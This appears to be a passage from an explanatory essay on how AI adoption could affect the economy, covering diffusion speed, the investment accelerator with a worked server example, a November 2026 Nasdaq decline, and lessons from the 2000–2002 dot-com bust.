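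The main disagreement is whether much better AI would also spread faster. An AI system that could do a whole job might need less reorganisation than a tool that does a third of it, since an employer could give it work much as it would a new employee. That would shorten the kind of delay that kept factories in steam-age layouts for decades. But hospitals would still be responsible for its mistakes, and customers and regulators would still have to accept it. We can't settle this from the adoption curves of personal computers and smartphones, because no earlier technology could do the work of installing itself.

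### How investment could fall before use does

AI use could also affect the economy through investment. Companies build data centres for the users they expect to have later, so their spending depends on how fast use is growing rather than on its current level.

Spending on servers can fall while use is still rising, because it depends on how much use grows each year. Economists call this the accelerator. Suppose a company needs one server for every unit of use. If use rises from 100 units to 200 and then to 300, it buys 100 servers each year. If use then rises only to 340, it buys 40, so spending on servers falls by 60% even though use has grown by 13%. In the worked example, the number of new users per year peaks in 2031 and is 58% lower by 2035, although total use and the gain in output are still rising.

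In practice the fall would be smaller, because worn-out servers need replacing and use per person can keep growing. But a few firms do most of the spending on AI, so investment could drop quickly if they stopped expanding.

The economic effects might begin with a fall in share prices like the one in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters linked the fall to worries about how companies were financing AI and what they would earn from it, and to the chance that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. An index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

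Use of AI was still growing by most measures at the time. Investors were reacting to what they expected, so their fears are not evidence that people were giving up AI. Those fears can still affect use later, because a company with a lower share price pays more to raise money and may build fewer data centres, which would push up the price of AI.

An AI investment bust would delay the economic effects more than it would limit them, provided people still wanted the product once investment recovered. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but the share of Americans using the internet kept rising throughout. Telephone companies had also laid far more fibre-optic cable than they needed, which later internet services used cheaply. An AI bust would leave less useful equipment behind, because data-centre chips go out of date within a few years, while buried cable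 lasts for decades.
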